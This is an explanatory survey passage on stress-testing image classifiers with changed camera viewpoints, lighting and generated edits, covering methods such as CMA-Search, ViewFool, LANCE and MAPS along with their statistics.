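| Collection and method | Stable | Unusual | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABO, first answer correct | 40.2 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| ABO, correct name among first five | 68.7 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
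| ABO, extra trained layer | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 |
| CO3D, first answer correct | 78.6 | 68.5 | 48.4 |
| CO3D, extra trained layer | 98.8 | 95.2 | 77.5 |

Random guessing among 103 categories would put the correct name first about 1% of the time and in the top five about 5% of the time. CLIP does slightly worse than that on accidental views of ABO objects. An accidental view seems to lead CLIP towards particular wrong names, as well as removing evidence for the right one.

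The extra layer's 63.2% complicates the claim that these pictures are unrecognisable. The layer may have reached that figure by learning what is in the catalogue. If most thin vertical strips in ABO are paintings, "painting" is a good guess for the next one. A person who had studied the same catalogue might guess equally well, so whether an object is recognisable depends partly on what the viewer knows about the alternatives. The figures for CO3D may be higher for a similar reason, since the backgrounds in real photographs can help identify the object.

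The comparison is partly circular, because CLIP's own features determine which views count as unstable for CLIP. It shows that CLIP is less accurate where its features change quickly, but it doesn't independently measure how hard those camera positions are.

An ordinary classifier must output a name even when the picture does not justify one, whereas a chatbot can say it is unsure. Michalkiewicz and colleagues showed pictures to LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process images. In pictures from accidental viewpoints, it described a dresser as a book and a couch as a close-up of a mobile phone. The researchers suggest in the supplement that such a model could express uncertainty instead. On that view, the model is at fault for describing the object confidently, even though the wrong name is excusable.

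### Do models fail on the same views?

If the camera position is the cause, different models should have trouble with the same views. The researchers measured this overlap with intersection over union, the number of views that two models both put in a group divided by the number that at least one of them puts there. The average was 0.99 for stable views, 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual views.

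The first figure means little because two models that each call 97% of views stable must have an overlap of at least 0.94, even if they disagree about every unstable view. The other two figures are more informative because two models that each picked 3% of views at random would have an overlap of only about 0.015. If the two models' groups are the same size, an overlap of 0.52 means they share about 68% of their accidental views, and 0.12 means they share about 21% of their unusual ones. Across pairs of models, the overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 for accidental views and from 0.02 to 0.28 for unusual ones.

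This pattern suggests that accidental views cause trouble mainly because of the object's geometry, while unusual views do so mainly because of the particular model. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the method, since k-means draws a boundary even between groups that blend into each other.

The mattress in the collection belongs to the unusual group. From the front it looks like a plain flat slab, and LLaVA-1.5 described it as a computer. The researchers suggest that CLIP's training images contain many more closed laptops than mattresses seen from this angle. This is a plausible guess, since those images are not public. Whether the error is a fault also depends on whether people can recognise the mattress in the same picture. The annotator sorted views into accidental and non-accidental but did not name the objects, so it is still unclear whether this error is a fault.

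### What people can recognise

People are very good at recognising objects in odd positions if they have time to look. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested 24 people and a range of models on pictures of 51 digital objects, shown upright or rotated. Each picture came with two names, one of them correct, so guessing would score 50%. These are some of the results, in per cent:

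| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Newer systems have replaced these models, but the human results still support the first condition. An unusual pose alone rarely makes an object unrecognisable to people, so a tester can usually treat an error on such a picture as the model's fault. The networks were between 91.1% and 100% accurate when the objects were only 10° from upright, so their errors came from larger rotations and not from the artificial look of the pictures.

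The choice of pictures put the networks at some disadvantage. The researchers had selected the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had mislabelled 45 of the 96 rotated pictures. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the 51 pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the other 45. People did equally well on both sets.

The five networks tended to fail on the pictures that EfficientNet had failed on, although people could recognise the objects. So if several models change their label at the same camera position, the position may be accidental or the models may share a weakness, and only a check with people can show which.

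A human score of 98.9% doesn't mean that people would correctly name the object in 98.9% of arbitrary views without help. Offering two names makes the task easier, because someone puzzled by a picture of a stretcher can look again after reading "stretcher" and "matchstick". In the test without a time limit, people had already seen the same pictures briefly. The researchers also left out objects that look the same from every side.

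People's accuracy also depends on viewing time. They took about two seconds per picture when allowed to, but at 40 milliseconds they did hardly better than the networks. Many of the pictures they got wrong at that speed showed a long object, such as a corkscrew or violin, pointing towards the viewer. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015), an 18-layer network outperformed people on the largest changes of viewpoint, but those people saw each picture only briefly before a second image interrupted them. Unlimited time is the better standard for deciding whether a test picture is fair, because a fair picture needs to contain enough information to identify the object, however long people take to use it.

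### Test images that change what they show

Unlike a camera move, a program that generates new images can change the object itself, for example from a mug to a bucket, without the tester noticing. Such programs usually start from an image with a known label, alter it until the classifier's answer changes, and treat the original label as still correct.

Riccio and Tonella used 220 human assessors to check this assumption for five test generators, which worked on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet photographs of pizza. Two assessors judged each image, and the researchers discarded it if the two disagreed about its validity. For house numbers, on average only 38% of the valid images still showed the original digit.

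The generator Sinvad had the largest gap between valid images and real errors. It produced 100 pictures of house numbers that the classifier supposedly got wrong. The assessors agreed about 74 of them and judged 67 to be valid, but only 9% of those 67, or about six pictures, still showed the original digit. In the other valid pictures, the digit had changed, so the tester's expected label no longer applied. The pizza results were better, with 83% to 100% of valid images keeping their label, but each generator produced only 20 pizza images.

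More realistic images do not solve the problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested diffusion models, which create detailed pictures by gradually removing noise, along with two older kinds of image generator. They used 364 assessors. With the smaller of two step sizes, the diffusion model produced these results for two ImageNet classes:

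| Class | Apparent errors | Valid images | Valid and still the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Pizza | 71 | 70 | 65 |

Fewer than half of the apparent errors on teddy bears were therefore confirmed errors, compared with 92% for pizza.

The search itself makes such false alarms more likely. It looks for images with a low decision margin, calculated here from the softmax values, with the starting image's class counted as correct. The search can lower the margin either by finding a weakness in the classifier or by making the teddy bear look less and less like a teddy bear, and it favors both equally.

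These percentages do not apply to tests that move only a camera or lamp, because the 3D mesh stays the same. The correct label can still change if other objects are in the scene. For example, if the camera turns away from a mug until a laptop fills most of the frame, "laptop" may be the better single label.

Automatic filters catch some bad images, but they don't check whether people can recognize what an image shows. The two filters that Riccio and Tonella tested measure how well a program trained on the classifier's training images can reconstruct a new image. They agreed with people in 78% of cases. But on the ImageNet task, they accepted every image, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. On handwritten digits, they rejected about two thirds of one generator's images because the background was not completely black, although people could read the digits.

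Other filters compare a new image with the one it came from, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). *DiffGAN* (2024) describes a filter that sets a threshold for structural similarity, a measure of how closely two images match, and acknowledges that the filter may remove some valid images. Both kinds of filter are poorly suited to changes of viewpoint. A clear picture of a chair from below may differ from both the training images and the previous view, so a filter could reject it even though it is the sort of picture the tester wants. An edge-on painting against a plain wall could pass because a thin strip is not unusual.

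### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

Rendered pictures can also mislead because of their materials, lighting or shapes. Leclerc and colleagues tested this using a real studio room and a digital copy of it, and real objects with matching 3D meshes. For each object, they chose ten rendered scenes, five that a ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five that it had labelled wrongly. They then placed the real object in the same position, used a phone app to refine the match, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both.

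The network classified half the chosen renders correctly, so its results on renders and photographs would agree 50% of the time even if the renders carried no information about which photographs it would get right. If it is right on a share a of the photographs, the expected agreement in that case is 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 for any a. The observed agreement of 85% is 35 points higher, or 70% of the possible improvement. If errors and successes on renders were equally likely to carry over to the photographs, about 15 in every 100 errors on renders would disappear in the real room.

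Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and drill than for the bowl, mug and sandal. Reflections from metal are hard to reproduce, and Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more careful surface settings might help. With ten scenes per object, one photograph changes an object's agreement rate by 10 percentage points, so the comparison between materials is tentative. The test used one room and one small network, and it counted two different wrong labels as agreement.

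The network had low accuracy on some meshes even in an easy pose on a white background, which made them poor starting points for testing. The table compares its accuracy on several meshes with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class.

| Object | Rendered in an easy pose | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Baseball | 100% | 66% |
| Lemon | 100% | 76% |

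The renders were not harder in general, but the network labels only 13.4% of the mug's views correctly, so an error after a camera move is weak evidence that the move caused it. Even if the tester starts from a correctly labelled view, switching to another view at random would produce an error about 87% of the time. A small camera step has to cause errors much more often than a similar step around a well-recognised object would before it counts as evidence of a special weakness.

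However, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the render is bad. The bowl and mug were among the objects with better agreement in the real room, which suggests that this network struggles with the physical objects too. Comparing a mesh with photographs of the same object can show whether the render or the network is at fault, which photographs of other mugs can't do. Alcorn and colleagues and Galella and colleagues each checked the objects they rendered.

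### A mug that is also a cup

The fourth condition fails when two names on the list fit the same object. ImageNet has separate classes for "coffee mug" and "cup", although many people would accept either word for a mug. When Leclerc and colleagues filled a mug with different liquids, they counted a change from "coffee mug" to "cup" the same way as a change to "bucket", so some of the instability they found may be harmless.

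A tester can separate faults from harmless label changes by writing down the set A of acceptable names before the test and counting an error only when the label is outside A. Suppose five neighbouring views receive the labels "coffee mug", "cup", "coffee mug", "bucket" and "cup". The label changes four times. If A contains "coffee mug" and "cup" but not "bucket", only the fourth label is an error, and the labels leave A once and return once.

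The set must not be too broad. "Container" would fit both the mug and the bucket, so it would hide the error of confusing them. The right choice depends on the task. A robot that fetches something to drink from can treat mugs and cups alike, but a shop that sorts its stock may need to tell them apart.

Researchers have handled overlapping names in several ways. Ollikka and colleagues replaced a wrong answer option if an ordinary person might confuse it with the right one, as with a golden retriever and a labrador. Michalkiewicz and colleagues preferred to count CLIP as correct on ABO if the right category was among its top five answers, because the shop's categories overlap. This rule is looser than a list of acceptable names, because the other four answers can be completely wrong.

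For models that write descriptions, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues generate a reference sentence from the scene parameters and compare it with the model's description using four similarity measures. They count a failure only if all four scores are low. This avoids penalizing a model for using different words for the same thing, but a description that wrongly says the seat belt is fastened could still pass if the rest matches the reference.

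## Searching a scene for failures

A tester who has decided which label changes count as faults must then find them. Trying every scene is not practical. MAPS describes a scene with nine parameters, so trying ten values of each would take a billion renders for a single mug, or about 116 days at 100 renders a second. The grid would also be too coarse, because ten values around a circle are 36° apart and a turn of about 8° can change a label. Halving the spacing of all nine parameters would multiply the work by about 512.

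Testers therefore render a small selection of scenes. They can estimate how often the model fails if they choose the scenes without looking at the results. Using each result to choose the next scene usually finds failures sooner, but then they can't make that estimate.

### Random and Latin hypercube sampling

In random sampling, the tester draws each parameter from its range, renders the scene and checks the label. If the model mislabels 30 of 1,000 random scenes, it probably fails on between 2% and 4% of all scenes in the range. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of renders, so it is the same for two parameters as for 54.

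Random sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If one render in 1,000 fails, a random sample of 1,000 renders has a 37% chance of missing every failure (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). After n renders without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Random values also bunch together. If a tester divides a parameter's range into ten equal strips and draws ten random values, on average the values fall in only 6.5 of the strips. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. For n renders, it works as follows:

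1. Divide the range of every parameter into n equal strips.
2. Shuffle the strips of each parameter separately.
3. For render k, take the k-th strip from each shuffled list and pick a random value inside it.

Here is a plan for five renders of the mug, with the camera's direction between 0° and 360° and its height angle between 0° and 50°:

| Render | Direction strip | Height strip | Values picked |
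|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144–216° | 10–20° | 170°, 14° |
| 2 | 0–72° | 40–50° | 25°, 47° |
| 3 | 288–360° | 30–40° | 330°, 32° |
| 4 | 72–144° | 0–10° | 110°, 6° |
| 5 | 216–288° | 20–30° | 240°, 28° |

Each strip appears exactly once in its column. Five renders would still cover every strip if more parameters were added, each divided into five strips. However, the method does not cover every combination of strips. No render in this plan has both a direction below 72° and a height below 10°, so the plan would miss a failure that needs both.

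### Random poses of 30 traffic objects

Alcorn and colleagues obtained an early result with random sampling. They bought about 100 digital objects and kept the 30 best, of which 20 were vehicles and 10 were other things found near roads. They first checked the renders by showing the Inception-v3 classifier each object from 36 ordinary views. It labelled 83.2% of these views correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so the objects are much better starting points than a mug that a network rarely recognises.

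They also made 116 pairs of a photograph and a render with the same background and nearly the same pose, and judged that most of the renders would pass for photographs if seen alone. In 71% of the 56 pairs that showed 17 additional objects, the classifier gave both pictures the same label. Where the labels differed, the model could have been wrong on both pictures rather than just one.

The researchers then rotated each object randomly around all three axes and placed it at random positions and distances within the frame. For the median object, the classifier was correct in 3.09% of poses. These poses include upside-down buses and objects very close to the camera, so the figure does not measure accuracy on what a car's camera would normally see. Alcorn and colleagues consider naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

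A second experiment started from 100 correctly labelled poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values. These are the typical results for the three rotations:

| Rotation | New values that gave a wrong label | Smallest change that gave a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tilting forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8.02° |
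| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

The smallest changes found to cause errors come from random values, so an untested smaller change might also cause one. Still, if 83 of 100 random pitch values fail and distance from the starting pose makes no difference, the closest failure should typically be about 1.5° away. The observed distance is 8°, so a correctly classified pose is usually surrounded by a small region of other correctly classified poses.

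The failures appeared to transfer to other models. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. But AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of a typical object, so its result is weak evidence that the models fail on the same poses. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector, is more informative. On 13 of the objects, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence.

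### Finite differences and differentiable rendering

A tester can find failures faster by measuring how the model's scores change as the scene changes. Suppose the decision margin for the mug is +0.85 at a camera height of 20°. The tester renders the mug at 19° and 21° and gets margins of +0.95 and +0.75. The slope is (0.75 − 0.95)/2 = −0.10 per degree, so if it stayed constant, the margin would reach zero after the camera rose another 8.5°.

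This is a finite-difference estimate. For a quantity L that the tester wants to lower, and a small step h in parameter θ_i, the slope is approximately

∂L/∂θ_i ≈ [L(θ_i + h/2) − L(θ_i − h/2)] / h,

with all other parameters fixed. The tester estimates the slope for every parameter, moves a little way downhill in all of them together, and repeats. Each step takes two renders per parameter, or 18 renders for nine parameters. The method also needs scores. If a chatbot returns only a name, the two renders will usually get the same name and the slope will appear to be zero.

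Alcorn and colleagues used this method to look for poses that produced a particular wrong label t. They lowered −log p_t instead of the margin, where p_t is the probability the model gives to t. They replaced each of the three angles with its sine and cosine, so that 359° and 1° count as close together. With the three position parameters, this made nine numbers.

A differentiable renderer can calculate all the slopes in one pass, without a pair of renders for every parameter. The program works backwards from the score to each pixel x_p, and from each pixel to the scene:

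∂L/∂θ_i = Σ_p (∂L/∂x_p)(∂x_p/∂θ_i).

The last factor is the difficult one to compute. With an ordinary renderer, a pixel beside the mug stays dark as the mug moves towards it, then suddenly turns white. The slope of the pixel's brightness is zero before and after the jump and undefined at the jump. The differentiable renderer that Alcorn and colleagues used replaces the jump with a gradual change, which gives a usable but approximate slope.

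They compared three searches. For each object, they took the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in random sampling and tried to produce each of them 50 times:

| Search | Runs that reached the target label | Highest probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a narrowed range of distances | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

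Alcorn and colleagues warn that the 32% cannot be compared directly with the other figures, because the two renderers used different lighting and differently prepared 3D meshes. They still believe that finite differences gave more stable slopes.

Every search had 100 steps after its starting pose, but finite differences in nine numbers take 18 renders per step, or 1,800 in total, while random search takes one render per step. The gap between the two methods might be smaller if both had the same number of renders. But random search may have had an advantage too, since the target labels were ones that random sampling had already found.

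Other researchers had different problems with differentiable rendering. Madan and colleagues found that it worked poorly when the scene had only a few parameters. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) found in *ViewFool* that it needed an impractical amount of memory. Calculating the gradients for one image of 400 by 400 pixels took more than 300 gigabytes on a graphics processor.

### One round of CMA-ES

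An evolution strategy searches without using gradients. It samples a set of candidate scenes, keeps the best ones, and samples the next set closer to them. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adjusts the shape of the distribution it samples from.

Suppose the camera starts at a direction of 0° and a height of 20°, where the mug has a margin of +0.9. CMA-ES draws six candidates from a round cloud with a standard deviation of 2° in both parameters:

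| Candidate | Change in direction | Change in height | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2° | +3° | +0.3 |
| B | +1° | +2° | +0.5 |
| C | +3° | +1° | +0.6 |
| D | −1° | +1° | +0.8 |
| E | −2° | −1° | +1.0 |
| F | 0° | −3° | +1.1 |

All six labels are still correct, so the search continues. It keeps A, B and C, the three candidates with the lowest margins. Their average change is +2° in direction and +2° in height, so the centre of the cloud moves to (2°, 22°).

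The covariance matrix describes the shape of the cloud. At the start, it has a variance of 4 for each parameter and a covariance of 0. The average squared change among A, B and C is 4.67 for direction, (2² + 1² + 3²)/3, and also 4.67 for height. The average product of the two changes is (2×3 + 1×2 + 3×1)/3 = 3.67. If the new matrix takes 70% of its values from the old one and 30% from these averages, it becomes

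C = [4.2, 1.1; 1.1, 4.2].

The positive covariance of 1.1 stretches the cloud along the diagonal where direction and height increase together. Its standard deviation is now 2.3° along that diagonal and 1.8° across it, so the next six candidates will tend to lie further along the path that has been lowering the margin.

Unlike this example, the full algorithm gives better candidates more weight, adjusts the overall size of the cloud and takes the cloud's earlier movements into account. But it still uses only the order of the candidates, so doubling every margin would not change the result. This is useful because scores have no common unit.

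### CMA-Search inside the training distribution

Madan and colleagues built their CMA-Search on this algorithm. It starts from a correctly labelled image and ranks candidates by the probability the model assigns to the correct class, lowest first. It varies either the camera or the lamps and stays within the ranges used for the training images. The search ends when the model returns a wrong label or after 15 rounds.

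The search success rate is the share of correctly labelled starting images from which the search reaches a failure. Madan and colleagues, who call it the attack rate, measured it on 20 images at a time and averaged ten repeats. The table gives the straight-line distance between the starting and failing parameters as a percentage of the parameters' range.

| Model | Accuracy on fresh images | Camera: success rate | Camera: distance | Light: success rate | Light: distance |
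|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |

ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, and the other four are convolutional networks. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are designed to be less sensitive to sideways shifts of the picture, but the search still found failures for both, possibly because moving a camera through a scene does more than shift the picture.

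The important finding is how close the failures were to the starting images. The success rates mean little without those distances, because random sampling across the whole range could also find failures often. The ResNet18 mislabels a quarter of all fresh images, so if its errors were spread evenly, five random scenes would include at least one error 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵).

The true distances may be smaller, because CMA-Search stops at the first failure it finds, which may not be the closest. It can also run for 15 rounds without finding a failure that exists, so the share of images with a failure within the allowed ranges is at least as high as the success rate.

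The comparison between models is less clear. The transformers have the highest success rates but also the lowest accuracy, so more of their correct images may have started with small margins. Each rate comes from 200 searches, so its margin of error is about 6 or 7 percentage points. The difference between 71% and 85% is probably real, but the difference between 42% and 36% could be due to chance. The camera and light distances also can't be compared with each other, because 2% of the range of camera positions and 2% of the range of lamp settings are different kinds of change.

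### Learning a distribution of bad viewpoints

CMA-Search returns a single failing scene. The failure can be hard to reproduce with a real camera, which will never be in exactly the right place, and it may depend on a small flaw in the rendering. Dong and colleagues therefore looked for a region of viewpoints from which the model usually fails.

Their method, ViewFool, uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), so it does not need a 3D mesh. A NeRF is a small network trained on pictures of one object from known camera positions. It estimates the colour and density at each point in space and can then produce a picture from a new position. Dong and colleagues trained one NeRF for each of 100 objects, using 100 pictures per object. The objects were digital models, which made the test easy to repeat.

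Let v be the six camera parameters, three for rotation and three for position, and let p(v) be a probability distribution over them. ViewFool looks for the distribution that maximizes

E_{v∼p}[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ·H(p).

The first term is the average loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The second is the entropy H(p) = −E[log p(v)], which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. The number λ is the weight on the entropy term.

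Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink onto the single viewpoint with the highest loss, because the average loss can never exceed the loss there. The entropy term rewards a wider region, where failures are more likely to persist if the camera is slightly misplaced or the picture is imperfect.

ViewFool starts with a Gaussian distribution and uses the formula v = a·tanh(u) + b to keep every camera position within fixed limits. It then draws viewpoints from the distribution and uses their losses to improve it. For example, suppose the Gaussian for the camera's height has a mean of 20°, and draws at 15° and 25° have losses of 0.4 and 1.6. Multiplying each loss by the draw's signed distance from the mean and averaging gives (0.4 × (−5) + 1.6 × 5)/2 = +3, so the mean moves up. If draws far from the mean have the highest losses, the distribution widens. This calculation needs only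 the model's outputs and avoids the memory problem.

The table shows how often the searches succeeded when both rotation and position could change. The last column gives the results for a picture of the original digital object instead of the NeRF's version.

| Model and search | Viewpoints drawn from the distribution | Best viewpoint, NeRF picture | Best viewpoint, original object |
|---|---|---|---|
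| ResNet-50, random | 54.0% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, ViewFool without entropy | 92.0% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50, ViewFool with entropy | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, random | 47.5% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16, ViewFool without entropy | 85.0% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16, ViewFool with entropy | 82.1% | 92% | 88% |

The entropy term slightly lowered the share of failing draws, as expected from a wider region, but more failures carried over to the original object, especially for the vision transformer. For ResNet-50, the gain was only four objects out of 100.

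Dong and colleagues set the camera limits so that people could recognise the objects, but the limits do not guarantee this for every picture. The camera could go all the way around an object, so the limits allowed an edge-on view of a painting. Some of the successes may therefore come from accidental viewpoints.

#### Several regions at once

A single Gaussian has one peak. Suppose the model fails on the mug from almost level with the table and from high above, but is correct in between. A Gaussian has to settle on one of the failing regions or stretch across both, in which case many of its draws land on correct views. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a mixture of K Gaussians:

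p(u) = Σ_k ω_k N(u; μ_k, σ_k²),

where the weights ω_k add up to one. Each component has its own centre μ_k and spread σ_k, so one can cover the low viewpoints and another the high ones. They called the method GMVFool and designed it to supply varied images for retraining.

| Model | Random | ViewFool | GMVFool, K = 1 | GMVFool, K = 5 | Entropy, ViewFool | Entropy, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
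| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 91.5% | 92.1% | 91.6% | −10.14 | −0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.6% | −10.38 | −0.85 |
| DeiT-B | 32.3% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 78.9% | −10.41 | −1.00 |
| Swin-B | 19.9% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 70.2% | −10.71 | −1.07 |

The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, but higher entropy still means more variety. Compared with one component, using five raised the entropy by more than 9 for every model and lowered the success rate by at most 4 points.

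The number of components explains only part of the extra variety. Splitting a distribution into five separate components can add at most ln 5, or about 1.6, to its entropy, so most of the increase must come from each component being wider than ViewFool's single Gaussian.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended version of the work, that GMVFool is 160 times as fast as ViewFool. At least some of this speedup probably comes from Instant-NGP, a faster kind of NeRF that they also adopted.

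### One failure nearby or many

A successful search shows that a failure exists, but not how common failures are. Suppose the classifier fails on 1 in 1,000 of the scenes within 5° of one mug, and on 600 in 1,000 of those within 5° of another. A good search will find a failure near both mugs, so its success rate will be 100%. Yet a robot using the classifier would rarely misname the first mug and would misname the second most of the time.

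Swin-B failed on 74% of the viewpoints drawn from ViewFool's distribution, but on only about 20% of random viewpoints. Quoting 74% as the model's error rate would be a mistake, because the search selected those viewpoints for the model's poor performance there.

Random sampling can be enough to find one failure. If a model failed on 20% of random views of each object, 20 random views would include at least one failure 99% of the time. ViewFool rendered each object about 5,000 times, using 50 draws in each of 100 rounds. The extra work is worthwhile when failures are rare, when the tester wants a failure very close to a view the model classifies correctly, or when the failure must still occur if the camera is misplaced.

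The share of random scenes that a classifier gets wrong also depends on the range. In Dong and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random viewpoints but 19% of the more natural views used to train the NeRFs. Neither figure is the error rate for a particular robot, because its camera has its own usual heights and distances.

If a tester knows how often the robot encounters each kind of scene, search results can be reweighted to estimate its error rate. Let q(θ) be the distribution that the search drew from and p(θ) the distribution in use. The estimated share of failures in use is

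(1/n) Σ_i 1[wrong label at θ_i] · p(θ_i)/q(θ_i).

With this method, if the search visits a region ten times as often as the robot does, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. The method doesn't work if the search never visits some places where the robot goes, so a separate random sample is often simpler and safer.

### Searching without a 3D model

Most photographs have no 3D mesh and only one view, which is too little for an ordinary NeRF. Madan and colleagues combined CMA-Search with a view-synthesis program for their tests on ImageNet photographs. The program represents the scene as a stack of flat layers at different depths, and near layers move further than distant ones when the camera moves sideways.

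The search could move the camera along three axes, but it could not turn the camera, zoom or change the light. The researchers left out new views that were blurred. They presented the resulting failures as examples and gave no success rate. Any program that generates new views from a photograph has to fill in what was hidden in the original, so an error could come from a part that was filled in wrongly.

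#### Editing a photograph through its caption

Generative image editing allows much larger changes. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, edit a photograph in four steps:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image.
3. An image generator changes the photograph to match the new caption and tries to keep everything else the same.
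4. The classifier labels the original and the edited picture.

LANCE discards captions that change the labelled object, and pictures whose changes do not match those in the caption. Unlike CMA-Search, it does not use the classifier's outputs to choose its next edit, so it is closer to sampling than to guided search.

Georgia Tech's *Stress Test Method Detects When Object Recognition Models are Using Shortcuts* (2023) explains that all the original test photographs showed seat belts in cars. When the researchers changed the vehicle to a bus, accuracy fell, which suggests that the models had been relying on the car to recognize seat belts.

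Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. As a control, they passed the photographs through the image generator without changing the captions.

| Model | Original | Control | Random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
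| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Accuracy barely changed in the control, so processing the pictures did not by itself cause the drops. But some edits may have changed the correct label. In one failed edit of a picture labeled "space bar", the generator turned a typewriter into a stapler. When 15 people checked 50 edited pictures, they found the original label still plausible for 95%.

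The remaining 5% matter because the drops are also small. In the worst case, a model that had been as accurate on those pictures as on the originals would get them all "wrong" after the edit, which would account for about 4 points of its drop. That is most of the drop for ResNet-50 and all of it for ConvNeXt, but only about a third for CLIP, whose original accuracy was lower. The share of bad labels is only a rough estimate because it comes from 50 pictures.

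Most of these edits are not small scene changes. Replacing the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers tests whether a classifier depends on the breed, which is a different test from moving the camera. Prabhu and colleagues say that their method could include changes to camera angle and lighting, but a tester would then have to check that the generator had moved the camera without changing the object.

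#### Searching a compressed space of images

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) instead trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. For handwritten digits, the list had 400 numbers. The search changes the numbers one at a time, rebuilds the image and keeps each change that brings it closer to the tester's goal.

When Kang and colleagues ran the same kind of search directly on the pixels, it produced images like television static, but searching a compressed representation produced images that looked like digits. A believable digit may no longer be the original digit, which is why human assessors confirmed so few of Sinvad's apparent errors on house numbers. Camera parameters are safer to search because changing them cannot turn a 3 into an 8.

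### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Newer tools make it easier to run these searches in detailed scenes. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built on Unreal Engine 5, a program for making video games. A tester can place objects, move the camera and collect pictures with short Python commands. The simulator also records how much of each object is hidden, which helps testers rule out pictures where the object is too hidden for anyone to label.

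Ma and colleagues demonstrated a search on Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects but does not name them. Their program draws camera positions around an object from a Gaussian distribution and compares the model's outline with the true one. It then shifts the distribution towards positions where the overlap is low, much as ViewFool does using classification loss. Their examples show the model failing on common objects in simple surroundings. A tester could use the same search on a classifier by replacing the overlap with the decision margin.

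Researchers are also developing lighting attacks on vision-language models. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) changes the lighting in a scene, and *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) concerns lighting that someone could set up in the real world.

LychSim can also take instructions from a language model, which can inspect the scene from several positions and move objects. In principle, such an agent could propose a likely weakness in a classifier, build a scene to test it and use the result to choose the next scene. In the published demonstration, agents designed rooms instead. They corrected some mistakes, such as a vase floating in mid-air, but left some objects overlapping. A tester using them to find classifier errors would have to check the scenes as well as the labels.

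## Which scene changes cause failures, and why

A search can find scenes close to one view of the mug where a classifier fails, but a list of those scenes does not show whether changes to the camera, the lamp or the background caused the failures. To find out, a tester has to vary each one independently for many objects and measure how much it changes the decision margin. Galella and colleagues did this with MAPS, which covers more ImageNet classes than earlier collections of controllable 3D objects.

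### The objects in MAPS

The researchers searched Sketchfab, a website for sharing 3D models, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and kept only realistic models. After removing display stands and other scenery by hand, they had 2,618 meshes in 560 classes, typically four per class. MAPS includes more than 80% of ImageNet's classes of furniture, vehicles and musical instruments, but only about 13% of its mammals, mainly because it has just five of the 118 dog breeds. The researchers scaled every mesh so that its furthest point lies half a unit from the centre, which makes a camera distance of 2 roughly equivalent for a mug and a train.

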